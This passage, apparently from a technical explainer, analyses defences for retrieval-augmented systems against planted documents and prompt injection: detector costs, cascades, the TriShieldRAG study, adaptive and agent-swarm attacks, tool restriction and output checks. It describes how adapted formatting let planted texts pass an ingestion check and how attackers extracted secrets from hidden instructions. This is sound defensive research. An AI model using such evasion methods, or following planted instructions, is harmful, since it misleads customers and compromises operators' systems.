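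Suppose queries to the busy service only ever reach a tenth of its passages. Checking those 100,000 passages costs $20, and rechecking the 2% of them that change each day costs at most $0.40 a day. The first-year total is at most $166, a tenth of the offline bill. For the changing archive, the cost is at most $0.32 a day, with no initial $2,000 scan.

In exchange, the first user to retrieve each passage has to wait for the check. With 2,000 popular passages changing each day, up to 2,000 of the 20,000 daily queries, or one in ten, would be delayed. The system can avoid most of these waits by rechecking a popular passage as soon as it changes, since someone will probably retrieve it soon.

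The arrangement is riskier when an attacker plants a document to answer one rare question. The first person to retrieve it may be the intended victim, in which case the only check happens while that person is waiting. If the check times out, the system has no earlier verdict to use and should withhold the passage.

Some work has to be done before a query arrives, such as redaction, PDF rendering and the comparisons between documents that CleanBase makes. The help desk could clean and redact every file at upload, run the paid detector on customers' tickets straight away, and leave old official manuals until someone needs them. It could work through the rest in quiet hours.

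### Measured prices and delays

The price of $0.0002 per check is an assumption. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) report measured figures for 33 detectors from 17 developers. They ran local models on one H100 graphics card, rented at $2.39 an hour, and called hosted models from a server in the United States. They timed each detector on one prompt at a time, and the delays for hosted models include network time.

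The table shows four of the systems they tested on prompt injection. The delays and prices are averages over six sets of prompts, and the last two columns apply the prices to the busy service.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Mean delay | Price per 1,000 | Offline cost | Runtime cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (local) | 92% | Under 1% | 0.21 s | $0.066 | $66, then $1.32 a day | $10.56 a day |
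| gpt-oss-120b (hosted) | 69% | 3% | 2.46 s | $0.136 | $136, then $2.72 a day | $21.76 a day |
| GPT-5.2 (hosted) | 66% | 2% | 1.25 s | $1.049 | $1,049, then $20.98 a day | $167.84 a day |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (hosted) | 46% | Under 1% | 2.03 s | $1.249 | $1,249, then $24.98 a day | $199.84 a day |

Input length strongly affects these figures. PIGuard averaged 0.21 seconds per prompt across the six test sets, but it took about 0.03 seconds on five of them and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long prompts. Most of the other test prompts were short requests, so a passage of several hundred words would probably take longer and cost more. An operator should time a detector on real passages before choosing it.

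Similar caution applies to the detection rates. Waibl and colleagues asked the three general models whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injected instruction, so a better-worded question might narrow the gap between these models and PIGuard. PIGuard's low false alarm rate may not hold for other text, since PIGuard flagged many harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests.

Batching, or processing many texts together, can cut the cost sharply. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a detector of harmful requests, took 0.19 seconds per prompt when it processed them one at a time on the H100. In batches of 512 on an older, cheaper card, it averaged about 0.01 seconds. For a million prompts of that length, the time would fall from 53 hours to under three hours, and the cost from about $129 to $4. Across ten local detectors, each tested on requests and on answers, the median saving was 26-fold, though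 part of it came from the cheaper card.

Offline screening benefits most from batching. At the measured speed, a full batch takes about five seconds, which doesn't matter during an overnight scan but would annoy a waiting customer. If the busy service paid a thirtieth as much per check offline as at runtime, offline screening would become cheaper after about five hours instead of 7.1 days. The real price difference would be smaller, because a runtime system can batch the eight passages for each query.

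With runtime screening, the operator also pays for idle hardware. At 0.19 seconds each, 160,000 checks would keep one H100 busy for 8.4 hours, which costs about $20. But queries arrive all day, so the operator would have to reserve the card for 24 hours at about $57. For an offline scan, the operator can rent a card for just a few hours.

### Running checks at the same time

Eight checks of 0.2 seconds each take 1.6 seconds one after another, but little more than 0.2 seconds in parallel if the hardware can handle them all at once. The number of checks stays the same, so an operator who pays per check pays the same either way. Likewise, the six answers that the 2026 RAGuard generates don't depend on one another, so the system could generate them together in little more time than one answer takes, but the operator would still pay for six.

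The system can also check the user's question while it searches for passages, and it can check the passages while the language model is already writing an answer from them. It holds the answer back until the verdicts arrive. If a detector rejects a passage, the system discards the answer and starts again without that passage. The average wait is roughly

max(T_check, T_write) + p × T_write,

where T_check and T_write are the times for checking and writing, and p is the share of queries that need a second attempt.

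If checking takes 0.3 seconds and writing takes 2, doing one after the other takes 2.3 seconds. Doing both at once takes 2.1 seconds on average if 5% of queries need a restart, but it becomes the slower option if the detector raises many false alarms. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 14% of the harmless prompts in the BELLS-O injection tests. At that rate, about 70% of queries with eight harmless passages would need a restart, and the average wait would rise to 3.4 seconds. The operator would also pay for the discarded answers.

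Checking documents while the model generates its answer is safe only if the system does nothing with the output until the check finishes. The technicians' assistant must not be able to send a command to a router while a check is still running, because discarding the answer afterwards wouldn't restore the customer's settings. Checking during generation also saves less time in a chat that normally displays words as the model writes them. If the first words would appear after half a second, any check that takes longer than that delays them.

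### A fast detector followed by a slower one

A cascade, like the two-model contract screen described earlier, can also reduce delay by sending only uncertain cases to the slower detector. If the fast detector takes time a, the slower one takes b, and a share p goes on to the second stage, the earlier cost formula gives an average delay of a + pb. This is better than using the slower detector alone only when

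a < (1 − p)b.

The same condition applies to money, and the contract screen meets it easily. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a paper on sorting records rather than security, extends the cost calculation to three stages. Every record goes through the first stage, and each later stage adds cost only for the records that earlier stages left unsettled.

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) measured such a cascade on users' questions about legal compliance. A simple classifier on an ordinary processor took 38.9 milliseconds. When its confidence was below 70%, the system sent the question to a larger model on a Huawei accelerator, which took 28.8 milliseconds to send and 21.8 to run. Only seven of 130 questions reached the larger model, so the average was 41.6 milliseconds, compared with about 51 if every question had gone straight there.

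That gain is modest, and it would disappear if the larger model's figure excluded the time needed to reach that model. The live test produced no false alarms on 48 harmless questions, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

Some cascades save much more. *Exstill* (2026), citing work by Kramár and colleagues, reports that a cascade for Google's Gemini passes about 8% of traffic to the larger model and does better than that model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations a language model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar findings elsewhere, in which adding a larger classifier behind a probe cost little more than the probe alone. A help desk that rents its language model through an ordinary interface can't read the model's activations.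 The hardest part for Google was moving from short inputs to long ones, so anyone screening long passages may have the same difficulty.

A cascade saves little if its first stage ranks texts poorly. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports a failed attempt to find pop-ups on web pages by running a cheap image classifier before a better one. The first classifier had to forward almost everything to keep nearly all the pop-ups, and it lost about a third of them when it forwarded only half.

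For security, the greater danger is a new type of attack that the first stage passes as harmless. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this with requests to websites, using Jev as the second stage. Screening ten million requests a day with Jev alone would cost about $93,000 a year, and forwarding only the most suspicious 20% would cut that to roughly a fifth, plus the cost of the first stage. Jev alone flagged 99% of one type of attack that was absent from the first stage's training data. The cascade flagged only 19% when the first stage was a simple model of character or word sequences, and 79% when it was a small language model.

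A set of fixed rules did better as the first stage, and the cascade then flagged 97% of the same attacks. But on recent real attacks, the cascade flagged 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. These attacks were web requests, so the rates do not apply directly to retrieved passages, but they show that an operator should test the whole cascade on attacks that are new to its first stage.

The operator also has to choose which scores are uncertain enough to send a text to the slower stage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a detector that flags anything above 0.15. With a range of 0.10 to 0.20, only borderline texts go to the slower stage. Widening the range to between 0 and 0.30 sends every low-scoring text as well, which for most detectors includes most harmless ones, and the slower stage then accounts for most of the time.

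It can be hard to tell whether a stage is worth keeping. Suppose three stages cost 1, 2 and 100 units per text. In an example from *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), the first stage settles nothing and the second settles 99% of texts, so removing the first cuts the average cost from 4 units to 3. If the first stage instead settles 10% of texts, all of which the second would have been unsure about, and the second settles another 80%, removing the first raises the average from 12.8 units to 22, because that 10% then goes to the third stage. These shares can change as users ask different questions, so the operator has to keep measuring them to notice if the cascade starts to lose money.

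### The slowest 5% of queries

A second stage can add little to the average delay but make some questions much slower. In Chen's test, it raised the average by less than three milliseconds, but the 95th percentile rose from 54.8 to 76.3 milliseconds, and escalated questions took 89.5 milliseconds on average. Sending every question straight to the larger model would have produced a higher average but probably a lower 95th percentile, since every question would have taken about the same time.

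As with timeouts, the risk of a long wait grows with the number of passages. If 5.4% of passages went to the slower detector, as 5.4% of Chen's questions did, and the cases were independent, about 36% of queries with eight passages would have to wait for at least one slow check. To keep 95% of queries clear of the slower detector, the operator could send it no more than

1 − 0.95^(1/8) = 0.64%

of passages. Likewise, for 95% of queries to finish within a time limit, each of eight parallel checks has to meet it about 99.4% of the time. In practice delays are not fully independent, because a busy server slows all eight checks at once. That would make fewer queries late, but those queries would tend to arrive together at the busiest times.

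Stored scores can reduce the number of slow checks. If the slower detector needs only the document, the help desk can run it at upload on every passage that gets an uncertain score. At query time, only live content and passages whose verdict depends on the question would still need the slow check.

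## How much the two stages stop together when attackers adapt

Screening text at upload and again at query time is worth the trouble only if the second stage catches attacks that the first one missed. Let m be the share of attacks that pass the first stage, and c the share of those that also pass the second. The two stages together miss

m × c

of all attacks. If each stage misses 20% and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If 90% of what passes the first stage also passes the second, both miss 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, and the second stage has added almost nothing.

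Separate tests of the two detectors can't show whether they miss the same attacks, because each can have a recall of 80% either way. To find out, the operator has to run the second detector on the attacks that the first one missed. The detectors are likely to miss the same attacks when both look for the same signs, such as well-known attack phrases. This overlap is less likely when one checks a document's source record and the other compares retrieved passages. An adaptive attacker increases the overlap by revising a text until it passes both checks.

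These rates apply to single texts, but an attacker can plant several. If five texts for one question pass or fail independently, and each has a 4% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. If each has an 18% chance, it is 63%. Five versions of one claim will tend to pass or fail together, so with an 18% chance each, the real figure would lie between 18% and 63%.

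### How false alarms add up

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% sounds precise, but in a store of 1,000,000 good passages it flags 5,000. At query time, if the system retrieves eight good passages and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁸ = 3.9%.

On a service with 20,000 queries a day, nearly 800 would be affected. Many detectors did much worse in the tests on harmless tool outputs.

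The errors aren't independent. A detector that wrongly flags a manual page once will flag it every time, so the affected queries would be concentrated on a few topics.

The operator also has to decide what to do when the two stages disagree. The table uses a 20% miss rate and a 0.5% false positive rate for each stage.

| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, 90% overlap | Good passages blocked per million, independent errors |
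|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either stage flags the text | 4% | 18% | 9,975 |
| Block only if both stages flag it | 36% | 22% | 25 |

When the two detectors miss mostly the same attacks, the choice of rule makes little difference to recall. The second detector is then more useful for confirming the first one's flags than for finding attacks the first one missed, as long as the two don't also raise the same false alarms.

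### A filter that removed rare documents

False alarms tend to fall on unusual documents, which may be the only ones that answer a question. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found this in a system that classifies network traffic. The system retrieves records of similar past traffic, each labelled as harmless or as one of nine kinds of attack, and a language model chooses a label for the new traffic. The simulated attacker added records of real attacks labelled "benign".

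The first version of the defence, tested in a pilot with 45 samples, included an outlier filter that treated genuine records of rare attacks, such as worms and backdoors, as suspicious. When planted records equalled 10% of the knowledge base, the system's macro F1 (the average score across the ten labels, where 1 is perfect) dropped from 0.176 without the defence to 0.071 with it. Scores from 45 samples are noisy, but macro F1 was lower with the defence at all five levels of poisoning.

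The researchers then redesigned the defence to move suspicious records down the ranking instead of removing them, and to check whether each record's content resembled that of other records with the same label. They used 499 samples to compare this version with a simple filter that removes records below a similarity threshold.

| Planted records, as a share of the knowledge base | No defence | Demotion | Removal |
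|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.188 |
| 5% | 0.238 | 0.230 | 0.166 |
| 10% | 0.221 | 0.208 | 0.163 |
| 20% | 0.208 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| 30% | 0.170 | 0.155 | 0.136 |

Demotion did far less harm than removal, but at poisoning levels of 5% and above it still scored slightly below no defence at all. Apurba and colleagues describe the result as recovery because they divide the defended score by the score of an undefended, unattacked system. By that measure, demotion recovers 59% at the highest level of poisoning, compared with 65% for no defence. They acknowledge that demotion can push useful records out of the retrieved set.

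The system was also weak even without an attack. The language model scored 0.270 on the same unattacked samples, compared with 0.678 for a conventional classifier. The size of the losses may be different in a better system.

### TriShieldRAG

TriShieldRAG combines checks at three stages, and Mohanty and colleagues tested it both against the original PoisonedRAG texts and against an attacker who knew the defence. The stages work as follows:

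1. An ingestion check scores each document for repetitive wording and suspicious patterns, and blocks it if either score reaches 0.5. A third score, for documents unlike the rest of the collection, was always zero because the program never calculated what the rest looked like.
2. A reranking step gives each remaining passage a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
3. Three language models (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the same passages, and the system accepts an answer that two of them share. If all three differ, it drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds one more vote. A question can therefore take six model calls.

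The trust score is

trust(d) = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance.

The source rating is 1.0 for trusted sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for untrusted ones. Consistency is the share of a passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages. Relevance has the lowest weight because an attacker can influence it most easily. A passage from a trusted source scores at least 0.45, so the system never drops it, even if it is false.

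The researchers used 100 questions from each set, planted five texts per question and retrieved five passages. They ran four trials on Natural Questions and three on HotpotQA, but did not run the complete system on MS-MARCO. The table gives average attack success rates, including those for a simpler defence that only filters by perplexity and removes exact duplicates.

| Question set | Attack | No defence | Simpler defence | TriShieldRAG |
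|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 77% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 85% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% | 85% |

Against the original attack on Natural Questions, the ingestion check blocked planted texts for 99 of the 100 questions in every trial. It depended on a single rule, which compares a document's wording with the target question and gave every planted text a score of exactly 0.5, just enough to block it. The later stages had almost nothing left to stop, so the fall to 1% is not evidence that three layers work better than one.

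### Whether the ingestion check ran before indexing

Mohanty and colleagues designed the check to examine documents before the system indexes them, but they say it can run on the retrieved passages instead when there is no permanent index. They regard the two as equivalent. In the experiments, the check most likely ran after retrieval, because the published algorithm takes the retrieved passages as input, the cost estimate counts only those passages, and the diagrams show the defended and undefended systems retrieving the same planted texts. Some doubt remains because one sentence in the paper describes the check as blocking texts "at ingest".

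Screening at upload isn't equivalent to screening after retrieval, because the decisive rule needs the target question, which an operator doesn't have at upload. Blocking planted texts before indexing also lets the search return other passages in their place, while blocking them after retrieval can leave gaps in the prompt. The experiments measured how often the system gave the attacker's answer but not how often it gave the right one, so they don't show how such gaps affect accuracy. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence for screening at upload.

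### What the adapted attack changed

The adaptive attacker had no access to the retriever and changed only the documents' formatting. All 500 planted texts for each of the three question sets then passed the ingestion check. On Natural Questions, the highest score was 0.31, well below the threshold.

The reranking step should still have had an advantage, because the researchers had tagged the planted texts as coming from a poisoned source. This gave each planted text a source rating of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary passages. A real operator would seldom have such a label, because applying it requires having already found the attack. Even with this advantage, the remaining stages gave no more protection against the same attack than having no defense.

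Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence was harmful on Natural Questions, where attacks succeeded 62% of the time with it and 56% without it. They point out that the rate with the defence varied by only one or two percentage points between trials. But every trial used the same 100 questions, so the small variation shows that the models answered consistently and doesn't show that the gap would appear with other questions. There was almost no gap on HotpotQA.

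The comparison also leaves out a benefit of the defence, which is that attackers must weaken their attack to avoid it. The new formatting reduced the attack's success against an undefended system from 79% to 56%, and an attacker would have no reason to accept that loss unless there was a check to avoid. If attackers use the more successful of the two attacks against each system, TriShieldRAG lowers attack success from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. These reductions are much smaller than the original results suggest, and a more capable attacker might eliminate them.

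### From no planted passages to five

Mohanty and colleagues tested the later stages by fixing how many of the five passages the system received were planted. The table shows the results for 100 Natural Questions queries with the adapted texts. Agreement is 1 when all three models give the same answer.

| Planted passages | Attack success | Average agreement | Questions that lost a genuine passage in the second retrieval |
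|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The last column shows that, in this test, the second retrieval threw out no genuine passages once three or more passages were planted. This casts doubt on the researchers' explanation for the higher attack success with the defence, which is that planted passages gain so much trust that the second retrieval throws out the genuine ones. It threw out genuine passages most often when there was no attack, because the models had worded the same fact differently and the system mistook this for disagreement.

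The vote may better explain the difference, since the undefended system asked one model and TriShieldRAG asked three. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the passages contradicted each other, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Running the three-model vote without the other stages would test this explanation.

### The poison-fraction limits

The consistency score is useful only while genuine passages share more words with the retrieved set than planted passages do. Mohanty and colleagues expected this to hold until planted passages became a majority, at a poison fraction of 0.5. They measured limits of 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO.

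They found each limit by interpolation. On Natural Questions, with one planted passage out of five, the planted passage's average consistency was 0.524 and that of the genuine ones was 0.534. With two planted passages, the averages were 0.633 and 0.501. The planted passages were thus 0.010 behind at a fraction of 0.2 and 0.132 ahead at 0.4, which puts the crossing at

0.2 + 0.2 × 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.132) = 0.214.

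A system that retrieves five passages can't have a poison fraction between 0.2 and 0.4, so the limits for Natural Questions and HotpotQA have the same effect. On both datasets, the consistency score favours genuine passages when one of the five is planted and planted passages when two are. On MS-MARCO, it doesn't favour planted passages until three are planted.

The limits are low on the first two sets because planted texts all make the same claim, so they share more words than independently written passages do. On MS-MARCO, the genuine passages also share many words because they are short web texts full of stock phrases. The researchers tried to predict the limit from the overlap within each group, but they rejected their formula because it implied a limit below 0.214 for MS-MARCO, where the measured limit was 0.558.

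An operator would therefore have to measure the limit on its own documents, and an attacker could change that limit by varying the wording of the planted texts. Staying below the limit doesn't make a system safe either, since a single planted passage out of five succeeded for 13% of the questions.

### Why three models agreed on false answers

The three models agreed most closely, at 0.96, when all five passages were false and the attack succeeded for 99% of the questions. With five genuine passages, agreement was 0.94, so no threshold on agreement could separate the two cases.

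Voting reduces errors when the voters make different mistakes. If each of three models gives the attacker's answer to 20% of questions independently, at least two of them do so for

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of questions. If they all fail on the same 20%, the vote changes nothing. Mohanty and colleagues chose models from three companies to make their errors more independent, but every model received the same passages. When all the passages say that customers can't return opened routers, a model that reads them correctly will give the wrong answer, and so will the other two.

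A retrieved set full of false passages defeats TriShieldRAG's reranking and voting stages together, because both depend on the set as a whole. RobustRAG avoids this problem as long as most passages are genuine, because each of its votes comes from a single passage.

### Stronger attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 published defences against harmful requests and injected instructions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), teams of cooperating AI agents attacked seven language models. The most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 66% of the test scenarios.

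Neither study measured the two stages of a RAG system together. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence separately, and Kurakin and colleagues turned off the Gemini models' external filters for their main tests. Both studies also dealt with instructions and harmful requests, not false claims. Their results still apply to RAG in that a low attack success rate against a fixed set of texts can't be relied on once attackers can revise them.

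### Filters against less capable attackers

Defenders of simple filters reply that most attackers won't go to this much trouble, and the evidence partly supports them. TriShieldRAG cut attack success from 79% to 1%, which is what an operator would want against someone who copies a published attack. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks on two of their 12 defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, compared with more than 95% for adaptive attacks.

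The attacker's skill also made a large difference in the swarm study. Three weaker Gemini attackers failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with 150 attempts and in 34 with up to 320. An attacker who has to upload a document and ask a question for every attempt would progress slowly, and a help desk could slow them further by limiting the number of tickets per account. But against weaker models, even the least capable attacker in that comparison was enough, succeeding in more than 90% of scenarios against each of the three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

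How much a filter helps overall depends on the share s of attackers who adapt. Taking the Natural Questions results at face value, attack success with TriShieldRAG would be

(1 − s) × 1% + s × 62%.

If one attacker in ten adapts, about 7% of attacks succeed, and if half do, 31.5% succeed, compared with 79% without the defence. Nobody has measured s, the share of attackers who adapt, for RAG systems, and it probably wouldn't stay constant. The adapted attack on TriShieldRAG required no new text and no computing power, and once someone publishes a way past a popular filter, unsophisticated attackers can copy it.

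A filter that needs little compute and raises few false alarms is still worth running against crude attacks. However, its recall on old attacks isn't a reliable estimate of what it will catch next year, and having a filter doesn't justify giving the language model more access.

### Restricting what the model can do

When a planted text passes both stages, two further things have to happen before it causes damage. The model has to follow or repeat the text, and the application has to carry out the action or deliver the answer. The share of attacks that cause damage is

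m × c × a × b,

where a is the share of the remaining attacks that influence the model, and b is the share of those that the application lets through. An attacker can try to raise the first three factors by rewriting the text. The last can be zero for a particular action if ordinary program code forbids it, because the code applies the same rule whatever the text says.

Such a rule would suit the technicians' assistant, which can operate routers remotely. When a technician asks for a summary of open tickets, the application can let the model read tickets and do nothing else. The model may still try to follow an instruction in a ticket to erase a router's settings, but it will have no command for doing so.

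The application must lock these permissions before the model reads any tickets. If the model could request more access afterwards, a planted ticket could cause it to do so. When a task requires a risky command, the application can show the technician the exact command and the router it would run on, then wait for approval.

Kurakin and colleagues didn't test limiting the model to the tools its task needs, but the scenarios in their swarm study illustrate how much this could achieve. In each scenario, the model had tools for the user's task and tools for an unrelated subject, and the attacker always tried to make it use one of the unrelated tools. For example, a model booking a tutoring session also had a tool for recording blood pressure. If the application had offered only the tools for the task, all of these attacks would have failed, however persuasive their wording.

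Real attackers could choose goals that the permitted tools can carry out. If a technician asks the assistant to reset one router, a planted text might give the assistant a different router's number. The application would then need a narrower rule, such as allowing a reset only for the router named in the technician's request. Kurakin and colleagues mention two designs that apply such security principles to agents, CaMeL and FIDES, but give no results for them.

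### Checking the output in application code

An attack can do damage without the model using a tool, because the answer itself can reveal a secret or repeat an attacker's telephone number. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared nine configurations for protecting secrets. They put three secrets, including a login token, into the hidden instructions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A second program posed as a user and tried to extract the secrets. It sent ten attacks per round and used the replies to improve the next ones.

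The table shows when each defence first had a severe leak, meaning a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Each secret counts for 0.3, and the rest of the score comes from other hidden text. The ninth configuration, with no defence, revealed everything within 25 rounds.

| Defence | First severe leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the hidden instructions | Round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 |
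| Priority levels for instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Round 277 |
| Output check | None in 500 rounds |
| All of the above | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output check | None in 500 rounds |

The input screening had two stages, fixed search patterns and then a language model that looked for attacks the patterns had missed. It was the first defence to fail, after fewer than 400 attacks. The exact order in which the defences failed may be partly luck, since the figures appear to come from one campaign per defence.

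The output check is a short piece of program code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the configurations that included it. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the figure may refer to each configuration.)

The result of zero leaks is limited evidence, because the scoring counted a leak only when the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words from the instructions. The output check blocked almost exactly the same replies, so one that conveyed a secret in another form could pass the check without being counted as a leak. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

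The last row of the table is better evidence for combining defences. With every defence except the output check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1, too low to include even one secret. The five defences that had each failed alone together protected all three secrets for 500 rounds. Combining defences can evidently add protection even against an attacker who adapts, at least for a limited number of attempts. But these attacks came directly from a user, so the rates don't apply to planted documents.

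An output check works best when the program can compare the answer with a fixed list. The help desk could keep a list of the company's own telephone numbers and web addresses, and block any answer containing one that isn't on the list. This would stop an answer that gave the attacker's number from the planted support ticket, even if every detector had missed the ticket and the model had followed it. The same code could look for passwords and card numbers, but it couldn't recognise private information that the model had paraphrased.

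The false refund policy is harder to contain because "14 days" looks normal in an answer. The help desk could store the official return period separately and compare answers with it, which is practical for a few dozen important figures but not for every claim in the manuals. It can also have the order system, rather than the model's answer, decide refunds by applying the official 30-day rule when a customer submits a return. The false page then can't cause a valid return to be refused, but it can still mislead a customer into not submitting one.
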